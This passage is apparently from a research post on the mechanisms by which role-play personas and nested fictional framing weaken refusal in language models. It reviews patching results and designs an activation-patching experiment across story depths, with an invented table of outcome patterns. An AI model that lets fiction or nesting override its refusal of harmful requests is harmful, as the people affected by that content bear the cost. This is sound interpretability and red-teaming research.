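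In the role-play study, the persona had the smallest effect of the three segments on its own. That seems to count against the idea that playing a role is what weakens refusal, since the persona should then matter most. Chowdhury and colleagues also replaced the outputs of two attention blocks and an MLP in Llama with their persona-free versions, and refusal changed by between −0.4 and +2.7 points on the reserved requests. The persona's effect must therefore run mainly through other components, or through several at once. Their personas are a sentence or two in one message, while the conversations that changed Gemma's representations had several turns in which the model had apparently already played along.

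The conversation results also raise doubts about probing for harm inside a fictional frame. If a direction that marks factual answers in a short prompt can mark non-factual ones later, a harmfulness direction found from plain requests may not track harm in the same way inside a role-play. A low score might then reflect a change in how the model represents harm, and a high score might not show that the model still represents the request as harmful. Lampinen and colleagues saw steering along a single direction have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They couldn't confirm that the model uses the factuality representations they measured, because they read them only after the model had answered.

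### Stories within stories

If fiction itself weakens refusal, a story told by a character inside another story might weaken it further. An experiment could vary the number of nested stories while keeping everything else as similar as possible. No published study seems to have patched activations between prompts with different levels of nesting.

The experiment would use four prompts per request. At depth 0, non-fictional text surrounds the request. At depth 1, the request appears in a story. At depth 2, a character in that story tells a second story that contains the request, and depth 3 adds one more level. All four prompts would have the same number of tokens, the same closing instructions and the same request at the same position. Each sentence that opens a new level would replace a neutral sentence of equal length. Benign counterparts of the requests would have the same four versions.

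The experiment would then patch activations between neighbouring depths in both directions. Copying from depth 1 into depth 2, for example, tests whether undoing one level brings back some refusal. With a coarse sweep of eight layers and two token groups (the request tokens and the answer-start tokens), the three neighbouring pairs would take 3 × 2 × 8 × 2 = 96 patched runs per request.

The behaviour without patches comes first. Here are three invented patterns for the logit difference D, where a positive value favours refusal:

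| Depth | Graded | One step | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| 1 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In the **graded** pattern, each level lowers D by 2, and each patch from the shallower neighbour could restore up to 2. This pattern would be the best evidence that fiction matters, because the prompts at depths 1, 2 and 3 are all stories and differ mainly in how deeply they embed the request. The model might represent something like distance from reality. To test this, the experimenter could calculate the average change in state from each depth to the next. If the three changes point in nearly the same direction, a single quantity probably increases with depth; otherwise, each level may weaken refusal in its own way.

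A graded pattern could also arise because more deeply nested prompts are harder to follow. Asking the model who is speaking in the benign versions would show whether it keeps track of the levels. Another control is a prompt with three separate stories, one after another, and the request in the last. It has as many stories as the depth-3 prompt, but the request is only one level deep. If it weakens refusal just as much, the effect comes from the number of stories rather than the nesting.

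In the **one-step** pattern, the first level of fiction would have an effect and extra levels would add nothing further. Only the patch between depths 0 and 1 would have a gap to close, so the experimenter should report the raw change in D for the other two pairs. This pattern is weaker evidence about fiction than a graded result, because the step from non-fiction to a story also introduces characters, dialogue and a different tone.

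A **null** result means depth makes no difference to D. If D is low throughout, as in the table, non-fictional text with the same closing instructions already removes refusal, which would favour the third or fourth explanation. Replacing the closing instructions with neutral text would then distinguish between those two. If D is high throughout, the stories don't weaken refusal, so there is no effect to investigate by patching.

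D might also fall with depth while none of the patches has an effect. Depth would then influence the reply through tokens outside the two patched groups, most likely the tokens of the stories. These can be patched too because the prompts have equal lengths, but only the tokens after the last changed sentence would represent the same words in both prompts.
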